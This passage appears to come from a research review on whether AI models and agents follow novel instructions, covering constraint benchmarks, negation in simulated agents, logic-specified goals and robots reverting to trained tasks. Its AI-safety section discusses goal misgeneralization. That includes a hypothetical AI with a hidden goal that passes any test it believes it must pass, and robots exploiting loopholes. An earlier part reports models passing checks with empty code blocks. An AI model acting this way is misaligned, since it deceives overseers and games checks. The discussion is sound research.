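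Vasileva's finding that few pairs of constraints specifically conflict still holds. If satisfying one constraint made a model more likely to break another, the correlation between them would be negative. Only one of the 601 pairs had a correlation below −0.05. The strongest positive correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

### Understanding a constraint and keeping to it

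These prompts are compositional only in a weak sense, since they just ask the model to satisfy every constraint on a list. GPT-5.5 satisfied 98.4% of constraints given alone and 53.0% of those given in groups of twelve. The constraints were worded the same way in both cases, so a failure to understand them individually cannot explain the drop.

Vasileva tries to separate comprehension of a constraint from maintenance, the paper's term for keeping to it throughout the response. The checking programs give partial credit as well as a pass or fail, so a 48-word text fails a 50-word target but scores about 0.96. Vasileva treats a high partial score with a low pass rate as a sign that the model understood the constraint but did not keep to it. The gap was largest for the constraint against using any word twice, where the average partial score was 78.6% and the pass rate 28.4%. Performance on constraints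 with large gaps also fell the most as more constraints were added.

Partial credit is weak evidence of understanding, though. Most words in a short essay occur only once anyway, so a model that ignored the instruction could score well. Vasileva found a more informative mistake in an earlier version of the test. Some models wrote an essay without the letter "j", then added a note saying they had avoided the letter "j". They had plainly worked out what the constraint was and followed it in the essay, but did not apply it to the note.

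Revision helped only modestly, although slips made during writing should be easy to fix on a second look. When three models reread and revised their answers, success rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. Giving three other models five attempts brought only about two fifths of the improvement expected from independent tries, because they tended to fail the same prompts each time. Some failures evidently occurred because the prompt was too hard for the model, not because of bad luck.

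A response can also pass the check without doing what was asked. When a prompt required a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% of passing responses contained empty blocks. Empty blocks meet the literal instruction, but few users would want them.

### Rules, familiar patterns and room to work

On the rule reading, a model knows that every item on the list must hold but cannot keep track of them all, just as people lose their way in deeply nested sentences. If so, more room to work should help. Asking models to plan first made no consistent difference, but raising the limit on output length did help. With the higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro first failed more than half of its prompts at five constraints instead of three, so part of the measured decline came from responses that ran out of space.

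If the recombination reading is right, a model should do best on combinations that are common in its training data, such as a bulleted list with a word limit. Vasileva found that almost no pairs were easier or harder together than expected from their separate rates, except those that share a feature. This counts somewhat against the reading. But nobody measured how common the combinations were in training, and Vasileva leaves the effect of novelty for future work.

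Tasks in which one step acts on the result of another give the recombination reading more support. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave twelve open models examples of two simple operations, marked by arbitrary symbols. In one task, an asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign meant "swap the words". The prompt also contained a few examples with both symbols. With both symbols, "rich humble" should become "proud poor". Models often performed only one operation, giving "poor proud" or "humble rich". More examples of the single operations usually worsened performance on the combined task, because the models matched the new query to the nearest examples instead of treating them as steps. Most of these models are now old, and the newest was either Llama 3.3 or a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek's.

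*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on web pages built from familiar components such as menus and forms. As the number of components rose from three to eight, success fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then had each model split the page into parts, try actions on each part, and use the successful trials as examples for the whole page. With eight components, success rose to 61% and 88%, respectively. The models therefore had most of the abilities they needed but could not use them all at once on a crowded page. Splitting the page was not the only cause of the recovery, because the method also tested the trial actions by running them.

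### Newer models on several constraints

Later tests show steady improvement on some tasks and much less on others. On IFBench, a test of unfamiliar constraints, Grok 4.3 had the top score in mid-2026, at 83.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. *LIFT* (2026), which spreads constraints over the sections of a document, reports that adding constraints hardly affects the performance of Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 but steadily lowers that of smaller models.

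*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a harder test, which took constraints from IFBench and added up to three of them at different points in a conversation. The final response had to satisfy them all. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so on 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, so forgetting does not seem to be the main problem. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its success rate from 22.3% to 37.6%.

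Xu and colleagues also report that with three constraints most models kept about a third of their single-constraint success rate, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. If failures on each constraint were independent, a model with a 41% rate would keep only 17% of it, and a model with a 16% rate would keep less than 3%. Task selection may explain some of the difference, because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could solve in eight tries, which would remove many of the hardest combinations.

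Neither Vasileva nor Xu and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026. The best evidence about such models comes from other kinds of tasks.

### Unfamiliar games and open problems

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players must find out by experimenting what the controls do, which rules apply and what counts as winning. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 99.9% and beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation, who credits Astra with a greater ability to explore and solve unfamiliar environments.

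Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the foundation's finding that this run used software adapted to OpenAI's models, and that the model scored 70.3% with the standard software. The adapted software therefore accounts for some of the perfect score. But 70.3% is still far above what any model could score in March, and it is hard to explain as substituting familiar words, since the games supply no sentence to match.

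The mathematical results are stronger evidence still, because nobody had solved the problems before, so the training data could not contain the answers. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes how an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a many-sided solid in high dimensions. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies each step.

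A long proof is new in the same way as a deeply nested sentence, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. It also requires great reliability. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would get a whole thousand-step proof right about 0.004% of the time. To succeed, a model must get far fewer steps wrong or find and repair its mistakes. Vasileva's models wrote under a tight length limit and had no program to check their answers, so their collapse at around six constraints is not a general limit on how much a language model can combine.

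Such proofs recombine known techniques, as a defender of the recombination reading could point out, but so does most human mathematics. A model has to respect the conditions under which a technique works in order to choose it, adapt it to a new object and use its result in the next step. If "recombination" includes all this, it differs little from applying rules. In its original, narrower sense, it does not plausibly explain these proofs.

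These successes do not show that the models are systematic everywhere. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, and according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), its model had received about 4,000. An unsolved problem is not evidence that the model lacks a rule, since the problem may be too hard. But a list of solved problems cannot show whether the model would also handle every small variation on them, as a test of systematicity requires.

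These tasks also provide little evidence about instructed goals. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to discover the goal and is not told to produce an unusual outcome. In mathematics, the problem statement fixes the goal exactly. Models would be expected to have learned to pursue both kinds of success, winning the game and proving the theorem. Neither task includes a case like the blue ball by the door, where training favours something other than what was asked.

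## What each reading predicts about an instructed goal

The rule reading and the recombination reading describe how a model works out an instruction. Neither predicts what the model will do without an added assumption about what drives its actions. In an invented example, a hospital robot is told to "bring the red cup to the nurse without entering the ward". In training, the robot delivered red trays and blue cups but never a red cup. The nurse was usually in the ward, so most deliveries to the nurse ended there. The robot can answer questions, so researchers can check what it takes the instruction to mean before it moves.

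Three hypotheses about this robot make different predictions:

- Rules that govern action: the robot works out the requested outcome from the words and the grammar, and this outcome determines what it does.
- Recombination within coverage: the robot copes as long as swapping familiar parts leads back to something in its training. Beyond that, it treats the instruction as the nearest familiar one and acts accordingly.
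- Interpretation without pursuit: the robot works out the outcome correctly, but something else determines what it does, such as its usual routine.

Mixtures of these readings are possible. The robot might have a general rule for colours but rely only on familiar patterns for conditions, or it might misread the instruction and then skilfully pursue the misreading.

### Four changes and their predicted effects

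| What changes | Rules that govern action | Recombination within coverage | Interpretation without pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairing: "red cup" | Takes the red cup | Takes the red cup if training had enough similar pairings | Says which cup is red, but takes it only if routine leads there |
| Added condition: "without entering the ward" | Stops at the door and calls the nurse | Obeys if training had the condition with similar deliveries; otherwise goes in | Says the ward is off limits, then goes in |
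| Familiar scene: a counter where training always asked for the blue cup | Takes the red cup | Probably takes the blue cup | Says it should take the red cup, then takes the blue one |
| Separated features: the nurse, always at the desk in training, is by the lift | Goes to the nurse if it has learned that "nurse" means the person | Could go to either | Points out the nurse, then goes to the desk |

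The new pairing is the weakest test. If the red cup is the only cup in sight, all three hypotheses predict success, so the scene needs at least one other object that the robot might plausibly choose. Recombination also predicts that success will depend on how much support the training gave. Chang and colleagues suggest that a rare combination can be effectively outside coverage even when it is in the training distribution. A recombining robot might therefore manage the red cup but fail with a red object it had seldom handled.

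The condition is harder to follow because, in familiar instructions, the words "entering the ward" mostly accompanied going in. A robot that matches new instructions to familiar ones could respond to those words by going in, even though the condition forbids it. Researchers should also give the instruction without the condition. If the robot stops at the door both times, the condition made no difference, and the apparent success may come from a faulty door sensor.

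Even a robot that pursues the delivery and respects the condition could go wrong by exploiting a loophole. Ngo and colleagues describe how a system that strongly pursues one goal may exploit small gaps in a constraint it has also learned. For example, the robot could stay in the corridor and push the cup through the door on a trolley. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the ward is closed, and that reason is not in the instruction.

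In the familiar scene, recombination and interpretation without pursuit predict the same action, and only the robot's answers can separate them.

The separated features are a problem for the rule hypothesis too. If the nurse was at the desk in every training episode, the robot could have learned that "nurse" means "whoever is at the desk", and it could combine words flawlessly but with the wrong meaning. Ngo and colleagues expect models to be more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, but here the person and the place correlated with reward equally well. Going to the desk therefore counts against the rule hypothesis only if other evidence, such as the robot's answers or its earlier training on text, shows that it knows what a nurse is.

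### Telling failures apart

In an incoherent failure, the robot's behaviour fits no outcome, as when it drops the cup or circles in the corridor. In a fallback to a familiar pattern, it carries out a delivery it has practised, such as taking the blue cup into the ward. In competent pursuit of the wrong outcome, it works towards some other result and gets round obstacles on the way. This last failure is goal misgeneralization if the robot was also capable of making the delivery it was asked to make.

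In an empty corridor, a robot falling back on a routine can look identical to one competently pursuing a goal. Researchers can distinguish them by blocking the usual route. The robot following a routine should get stuck at the barrier, whereas one trying to get a cup to the desk should find a way round. The difference is one of degree, since a routine with enough built-in detours would count as pursuing a goal under the behavioural definition that Shah and colleagues use.

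Incoherent failures do little to distinguish the three hypotheses, because a robot with perfect rules can still fail if its grip is weak. Falling back on a familiar behavior fits both recombination and interpretation without pursuit. If the robot competently pursues the wrong outcome, as the red-ball agent did when it stopped at the red cup, its answers help show whether it misread the request.

The robot's answers are also imperfect evidence. The part of the robot that talks may be separate from the part that moves. If so, a correct answer may show only that the talking part understood.

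### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should shift belief between two hypotheses:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that success on a covered pairing is 95% likely under the rule hypothesis and 90% likely under recombination. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would move from 50% to 51.4% confidence in the rule hypothesis. A failure has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.10, so it halves the odds of the rule hypothesis, but failures are rare. If the rule hypothesis were true, that person would need about 180 independent trials, on average, to become 95% confident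 of it.

Suppose the researchers add a condition that training never combined with a delivery, in a place where the habitual route goes into the ward. Success might be 80% likely under the rule hypothesis and 10% likely under recombination. Because success is 8 times as likely under the rule hypothesis, one success raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to 89%, and a second independent success raises it to more than 98%.

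Asking the robot beforehand where it may go brings in the third hypothesis. Suppose the probabilities for this test are as follows:

| | Rules that govern action | Recombination within coverage | Interpretation without pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| Obeys the condition | 80% | 10% | 10% |

If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, and the answer and the action are independent under each of them, one trial leads to these beliefs:

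| Result | Rules that govern action | Recombination within coverage | Interpretation without pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, obeys | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Right answer, disobeys | 14% | 21% | 65% |
| Wrong answer, obeys | 35% | 61% | 4% |
| Wrong answer, disobeys | 1% | 92% | 7% |

If the robot answers correctly and then disobeys, this favours the reading that it interprets the instruction without pursuing the goal. There is still a one-in-three chance that the robot either had the right rule but made a mistake, or answered correctly by luck.

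### Why similar trials add little

The figure of 180 trials assumes that the trials are independent, but similar trials rarely are. Suppose that under recombination, 90% of pairings are covered and always succeed, while the rest always fail, and that under the rule hypothesis, 95% always succeed and the rest always fail. Once the robot has delivered the red cup, both hypotheses predict that it will do so every time. The likelihood ratio for each further delivery is 1, so a hundred more successes leave belief in the rule hypothesis at 51.4%.

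Pruthi and colleagues trained small models that were right on 90–100% of new strings when the sequence of operations was familiar. But the models that gave only final answers scored close to zero on new sequences with no equivalent in training. Testing them on thousands more strings with familiar sequences would not have revealed this failure.

Repeating the trials helps a hospital estimate how often ordinary deliveries succeed, but it cannot show what will happen with a kind of instruction that the trials never include.

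A test outside coverage is informative only if the researchers commit to their predictions first. If a defender of the recombination hypothesis decides after a success that it was 70% likely all along, the ratio drops from 8 to about 1.1. Chang and colleagues' definition of coverage prevents this for small artificial tasks, but not for large language models, whose coverage is hard to calculate.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

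The idea that an AI could interpret a goal without pursuing it has a long history in AI safety. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote an essay around the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". An older parable by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user wants to save their mother from a burning building and asks for her to be far from its centre, so the device throws her out of the building. The device also has a regret button and must avoid outcomes in which the user presses it, so it drops a burning beam on the user before they can reach the button.

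Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* asks whether language models have weakened such worries. Barnett says an agent can fail to follow someone's intended instructions for two reasons. The instructions may not capture what the person wants, or they may capture it but the agent may not want to obey them. He reads MIRI's writers as having expected both problems to be hard. One of his examples is a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which fills a cauldron as instructed and floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

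Barnett's case that GPT-4 made human goals look easier to specify rests partly on its sensible handling of ordinary requests. It also rests on the fact that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. A system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, so giving such answers takes more than understanding. Barnett adds that the slogan does not answer this point. He reads Bensinger's genie as caring too much about the flawed objective its programmers wrote and ignoring their intention. A language model that follows the intention behind an ordinary request is not behaving like that genie.

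Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He says the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something complex into a system's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the system's predictions. In his view, better predictions help with this only as much as smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. He would want an advanced system to value things like "corrigibility", roughly, accepting correction from people, and he thinks ordinary human text does not teach such values because humans do not have them. Another commenter objects that people do write about these ideas, so a model can learn the concepts.

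A model may know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares thinks this is far from being able to identify goals that would remain good if a very powerful system pursued them as hard as it could. But he thinks most of the difficulty is in getting such a system to pursue any chosen goal.

Bensinger argues that knowledge should come more easily than motivation because a system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and performs worse at many tasks. A system with the wrong preferences can still be just as good at astronomy or economics. A commenter replies that wrong preferences also reduce the system's reward if developers include plenty of examples of good conduct in training and penalise bad conduct.

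Bensinger answers by imagining an AI whose developers want it to fill the universe with diamond. The AI wants to calculate digits of pi, but it believes making diamonds will serve that aim, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds. Training gives it the same reward as an AI that values diamonds for their own sake, so nothing in training corrects its goal.

Ngo and colleagues also argue that a model which understands its developers' wishes may not adopt them. The training algorithm, rather than the model, selects the model's goals. It selects for good training performance and for other properties, such as simplicity, which need not favour what the developers want. But simplicity can also help the developers. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues suggest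 that it had learned a general representation of obedience, because "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". Success in French is better evidence that the model pursues the goal of following instructions than another success in English would be, although pretraining on text in many languages had probably linked the French requests to English ones.

The two sides are partly comparing different hypotheses. GPT-4's sensible handling of everyday requests would be very surprising if models were literal-minded genies, so it is strong evidence against this, and Barnett is right that people who expected such genies should change their minds. MIRI's side is right that the same behaviour hardly distinguishes a model that pursues what its users want in all conditions from one whose habits match their wishes only in familiar conditions, since both would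 handle everyday requests well.

In the comments on Barnett's essay, a defender of the broom example says that even for small tasks it is hard to define an objective that a system could maximise without serious side effects, and that training offers no obvious way to avoid this. Another commenter objects that developers already train systems to do such tasks, but imagines MIRI's side answering that this approach will fail once systems make plans that humans cannot supervise. Tests on today's models can address only part of that prediction, by showing whether a model still follows an instruction when habit or reward favours a different action. They cannot easily detect the pi-calculating AI, which would pass any test that it believed it had to pass. But good behaviour cannot support that hypothesis either, since a model with the intended goal would behave the same way. Support for it has to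 come from arguments about what training tends to produce, or from evidence from inside a model.

How worrying this is also depends on how exact a model's motivations have to be for it to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* treats as a serious concern the possibility that training could produce strange drives that lead to disaster in unfamiliar conditions. It rates the danger lower than Yudkowsky does, because an AI with imperfect motives could still follow instructions safely if it reliably rejected options such as seizing power. By that standard, the hospital could tolerate a robot that sometimes brought the wrong cup, as long as it stayed out of the ward.

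## A simulated agent given new instructions

Researchers have run tests similar to the one with the imaginary hospital robot on simulated agents. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to act on short instructions in a simulated 3D room and then gave it new instructions. This agent had to carry out its instructions, whereas Lake and Baroni's networks only had to output the names of actions.

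At each step the agent received a first-person image of the room and an instruction in words, such as "find a toothbrush". It then chose one of 26 actions for moving its body, turning its head, or gripping, moving and rotating objects. Finding an object took about 20 actions. One part of its network processed the image, another processed the words, and a recurrent network combined the results with a memory of earlier steps. These were standard components, with no built-in mechanism for combining verbs with nouns.

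### Lifting and putting

The room held two objects. When told to "find a helicopter", the agent had to move within two metres of the helicopter and look at it for five steps without lifting it. When told to "lift a helicopter", it had to hold the helicopter at a height of more than half a metre for two seconds. The agent earned a reward if it did this with the right object. If it chose the wrong one, the episode ended with no reward.

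In training, the agent had to find every object in a set but lift only some of them. Helicopters, trains and vases were among the 12 kinds that it only had to find. When tested on lifting these too, it succeeded almost perfectly. This is modest evidence that the agent pursued the goal in an instruction as well as interpreting it. Whenever a training instruction named a helicopter, the agent was rewarded for leaving it where it was, yet it lifted the helicopter when the verb changed to "lift".

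In a harder task, the room contained a bed, a tray and three smaller objects. The agent practised lifting every kind of smaller object but practised putting only about 20 kinds on the bed or tray. When Hill and colleagues told it to put ten other kinds there, such as a teddy or a sponge, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Picking one of the three objects at random would have worked at most a third of the time.

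The simulation made this easier than it sounds. A white box appeared around any object within reach, a vertical line showed where a held object would land, and lifting worked the same way for every shape. The agent could succeed by going to the named object and running a practised routine for the verb. The result fits the rule reading, in which the agent had learned that the verb specifies the action and the noun its object. It fits the recombination reading equally well, in which the agent put "teddy" where "mug" had been, because each word appeared in a familiar position.

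Hill and colleagues also tested new pairings of colour and shape in a different 3D environment. During training, the agent saw red and green objects, and it saw hats and ice lollies in other colours, but never a red or green hat or ice lolly. The other object in the room could share the target's colour or its shape, so the agent needed both words to identify the target. It was right 97% of the time on the four new pairings, compared with 91% in a flat grid world. With only five trained agents in each environment, this difference was not statistically significant.

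### "Find something that is not a box"

The agent did much worse with negation. When the instruction was to find something that was not a box, the room held a box and one other object, and the agent was rewarded for finding the other object. In training, the agent learned to find every kind of object, but only some kinds appeared in negated instructions. The test used negated instructions with eight other kinds, including a teddy and a cushion.

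| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on those objects | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

An agent that ignored the instruction and picked an object at random would be right half the time. A score of 40% therefore means the agent went to the forbidden object more often than to the permitted one, so the word "teddy" was influencing its choice, but toward the forbidden object.

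Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent learned each negated phrase as the name of a list. With six training objects, "not a book" would mean "a basketball, bottle, candle, comb or cuboid block". This works perfectly in training, but the agent has no list for "not a teddy". All it had learned about the word "teddy" was that going to the teddy brought a reward, so it would tend to go there. In the same way, recombination predicted that the hospital robot would fall back on the nearest familiar instruction.

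Training on more objects improved accuracy, and both readings can explain why. On the rule reading, a hundred separate lists are much harder to learn than one general operation, such as "go to the other object", so the agent learns the general operation. On the recombination reading, more objects give the agent more support for treating one noun like another, and make it more likely that a test object resembles a training object. The largest training set included a pillow and toilet tissue, and the test set included a cushion and a toilet roll. But even if accuracy on those two test objects had risen from 60% to 100%, that would explain only 10 of the 18 points gained between 40 and 100 training objects.

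The gradual improvement fits recombination better, as it did when Lake and Baroni added examples with "jump". But the agent could also have applied the rule in some trials and guessed in the others, since applying it in 56% of trials and guessing in the rest would give a score of 78%.

### Negation from six objects

The design of an agent's network can also help it generalise when training is less varied. In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) trained agents in grid worlds with negated instructions about only six objects. Some agents applied negation to new objects. The agents that did so most consistently had image-processing layers that matched the grid, so that each square had its own place in the network's output.

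León and colleagues also checked whether the agents were following instructions. They made maps with one object that earned a reward and one that brought a penalty. A "reliable" instruction pointed to the first and a "deceptive" one to the second, so an agent that follows instructions should do well with reliable ones and badly with deceptive ones. On a scale where random movement scores 1, the agent with the matched network averaged 2.20 with reliable negated instructions and 0.44 with deceptive ones, though results varied widely between training runs. An agent with a network designed for Atari video games averaged 3.82 and 3.81. It ignored the instruction, but a comparison of rewards alone would have ranked it above the first agent.

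The length of training also mattered. A network of the type Hill and colleagues had used, fully trained with 20 objects, scored 1.18 with reliable negated instructions and 1.61 with deceptive ones. When León and colleagues used the version that had done best on a separate set of objects during training, the scores were 3.09 and 1.26. They think longer training turned "not copper" into a single word for all the other training objects, much as Hill and colleagues had suspected. Applying "not" as a general operation and memorizing a list of the other objects both work in training, so an agent can learn the general operation and then lose it without any drop in its training reward.

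Negation is also a problem for newer systems. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Tell Robot What Not to Do* that the robot control model π0.5 followed 2.60% of negated instructions in simulation, and 88.45% after extra training on negation.

### The agent's point of view

Hill and colleagues compared the 3D room with a grid world again, using a version of the putting task in which the agent practised putting only three objects on the bed. With seven other objects, it succeeded 63% of the time in the room and 40% in the grid world, where it saw everything from above. When they gave the grid-world agent a smaller view centred on itself, its score rose to 60%. It scored 64% with a centred view of the whole room, so the benefit came from centring the view, not from seeing less.

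In a view from above, the agent can appear anywhere in the image, so "carrying a mug towards the bed" looks different in every position. In a view centred on the agent, the agent is always in the same place, so many of these situations look alike.

Moving around also helped. Hill and colleagues trained a nearly identical network to say whether a named object was on the left or the right of a still image. This network was right on 80% of new colour and shape pairings, while an agent that could walk up to the objects was right on all of them. Part of the gap may come from distant objects being harder to see, since the still-image network also did slightly worse in training. Another agent received no words and had to infer from its first reward which type of object to collect. It also handled new pairings, so regular language cannot be the only cause of the generalization.

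Supporters of the rule reading can say that a consistent and varied view helps the network separate an object from its position and background, which gives it cleaner parts to combine, while supporters of the recombination reading can say that it makes more test scenes resemble training scenes. Hill and colleagues compare the varied views to data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of examples to the training data. They also concede that one can always describe their agent's generalization as interpolation, or filling in between familiar cases.

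### Goals written in logic

Other researchers write instructions in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and U for "until", the instruction "reach a, then b, and never touch c on the way" becomes

¬c U (a ∧ (¬c U b))

The agent must avoid c until it reaches a, and then avoid c until it reaches b. A program can check a record of events against such a formula, so researchers can generate huge numbers of instructions and reward each one correctly.

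León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, used a program to split long formulas into single steps for a network. Going to a red square in a corner takes the same movements as going to a green square in that corner, so they gave the network a narrow channel for a "latent goal", which combines the instruction with the scene. A second channel describes the scene without access to the instruction. On the largest maps, the best network of this kind scored 33% higher than the best standard network in one environment and 22% higher in another.

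They also varied the instruction while keeping the real task the same, which was to avoid c until reaching p. One latent-goal network scored 70.6 with the full instruction, 18.0 when the constraint was left out, and 11.0 when instructed to go through c, slightly below the 12.5 for random movement. The stated constraint was clearly guiding its actions. One of the standard networks scored 17.5 with the full instruction and 19.9 without the constraint, so stating the constraint didn't help it.

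A more recent method comes from Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*. It works as follows:

1. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of the stages of the task and the events that lead from one stage to the next.
2. The program searches this diagram for routes that complete the task.
3. For each step on a route, it writes one short logical condition to bring about and another to avoid.
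4. A learned estimate of the chance of success picks a route, and the learned policy chooses movements based on its conditions and the agent's observations.
5. A labelling function reports what is now true, such as "carrying a crate". When the agent completes a step, the program updates the conditions.

Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents in a simulated warehouse on conditions with at most two parts, then tested them on conditions with three, such as carrying a crate and a vase while in region A. Success rates on six such tasks ranged from 77% to 97%. Agents trained on sequences of one or two steps also did well when tested on much longer ones, of up to 12 steps.

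### The learned policy and the supplied structure

Much of the success on long sequences comes from the program. It works out what the formula requires, keeps track of completed steps and gives the policy the steps that come next, much as a harness does for a language model. The policy receives a longer list than it did in training, but it only has to achieve one condition at a time.

Jackermeier and colleagues compared their method with two older ones, LTL2Action and DeepLTL, which supply less of the goal's structure.

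| Method | What the policy receives | Average success on 18 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The part of the formula still to be satisfied | 45% |
| DeepLTL | A sequence of steps, each described by listing the situations that count | 82% |
| Jackermeier and colleagues | A sequence of steps, each described by short logical conditions | 94% |

The methods also differ in other ways, such as their networks and, for LTL2Action, the training exercises. In a more direct test, general-purpose networks replaced only the part of the network that processes the logical conditions, and the agents did worse. The original part has a fixed place for "and", "or" and "not", and it applies the same learned operation to every negated symbol, so it cannot store "not copper" as a separate word. But the test instructions only combined familiar symbols, so they do not show whether this agent could extend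 negation to a new object, which Hill and colleagues tested with theirs.

The agent still has to learn how the world works, both to act and to estimate its chance of success. In one environment, all the green zones disappeared when the agent entered a purple one. The formula for "visit purple and visit green" does not include this rule, so the agent had to have learned to go to green first, and it completed the task 95% of the time. A method that considered only one step at a time succeeded 51% of the time. Choosing a route by its predicted success also comes close to the more demanding kind of pursuit that Ngo and colleagues describe.

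These agents are therefore better evidence about how well AI models pursue goals than about how well they interpret them. Someone has already translated the goal into a formula, and if the translation is wrong, the agent will competently pursue the wrong outcome.

Jackermeier and colleagues assume that the labelling function is known and correct, but in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) had their agent learn it instead of supplying it themselves. The agent guessed which symbol applied to each image, such as "egg" or "lava", and the formula determined what reward those guesses implied. The agent then used differences between the implied and actual rewards to correct its guesses. On new formulas, it did almost as well as an agent that received the true symbols. It had learned what the symbols refer to, but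 it still relied on the formula for how they fit together.

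## Instructions that conflict with the usual task

The agent in Hill and colleagues' simulated room had to use its instructions, because either object in front of it could be the target. Robots often learn in scenes where only one task comes up, so they could do well in training while ignoring their instructions. Researchers can check for this with a counterfactual instruction, which is a feasible request in a familiar scene where the robot was always given a different task in training. The hospital robot received one when the nurse asked for a red cup from the counter where it had always fetched blue ones.

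### How a robot learns the LIBERO tasks

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually build one in three stages:

1. They start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text and can, for example, find a named object in a picture.
2. They train it on a large collection of robot demonstrations. Each demonstration is a recording of images and arm movements, labelled with a single instruction.
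3. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of the particular tasks they want it to do.

In the last two stages, the training procedure compares the model's movements with the recorded ones and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The procedure doesn't check whether the model used the instruction. If the images are enough to predict the movements, a model can match them equally well without using the instruction.

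LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for fine-tuning and testing such models. The test tasks are the same as the demonstrated ones, and in three of its four suites the scene reveals the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models without instructions, the best known being π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a different model that never received any instructions.

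| LIBERO suite | Scenes and tasks | π0.5 with instruction | π0.5 without | Model that never had instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Each starting layout has one task | 98.8% | 68.2% | 90.2% |
| Object | Each target has its own set of surrounding objects | 98.2% | 56.6% | 99.6% |
| Long | Each scene has one task | 92.4% | 71.6% | 86.0% |
| Goal | One scene has ten tasks | 98.0% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
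| Average | | 96.9% | 51.7% | 71.4% |

A model can therefore average 71.4% on LIBERO without reading the instructions. π0.5 scored lower without them, but it had always received an instruction before, so the unfamiliar empty input may have caused some of its failures. Only the Goal suite requires the instructions. Without them, both models scored about 10% there, which is what a robot would score by doing the same task every time.

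### The old task wins

Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 counterfactual tasks in LIBERO's scenes. In some tasks, the requested object had only been part of the background, and in others it had never appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot finished the requested task, and whether it finished the task it had always been given in that scene during training.

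| Model | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0, its predecessor | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT had scored 97.1% on the standard tasks, slightly more than π0.5, so the standard score gave no warning of this.

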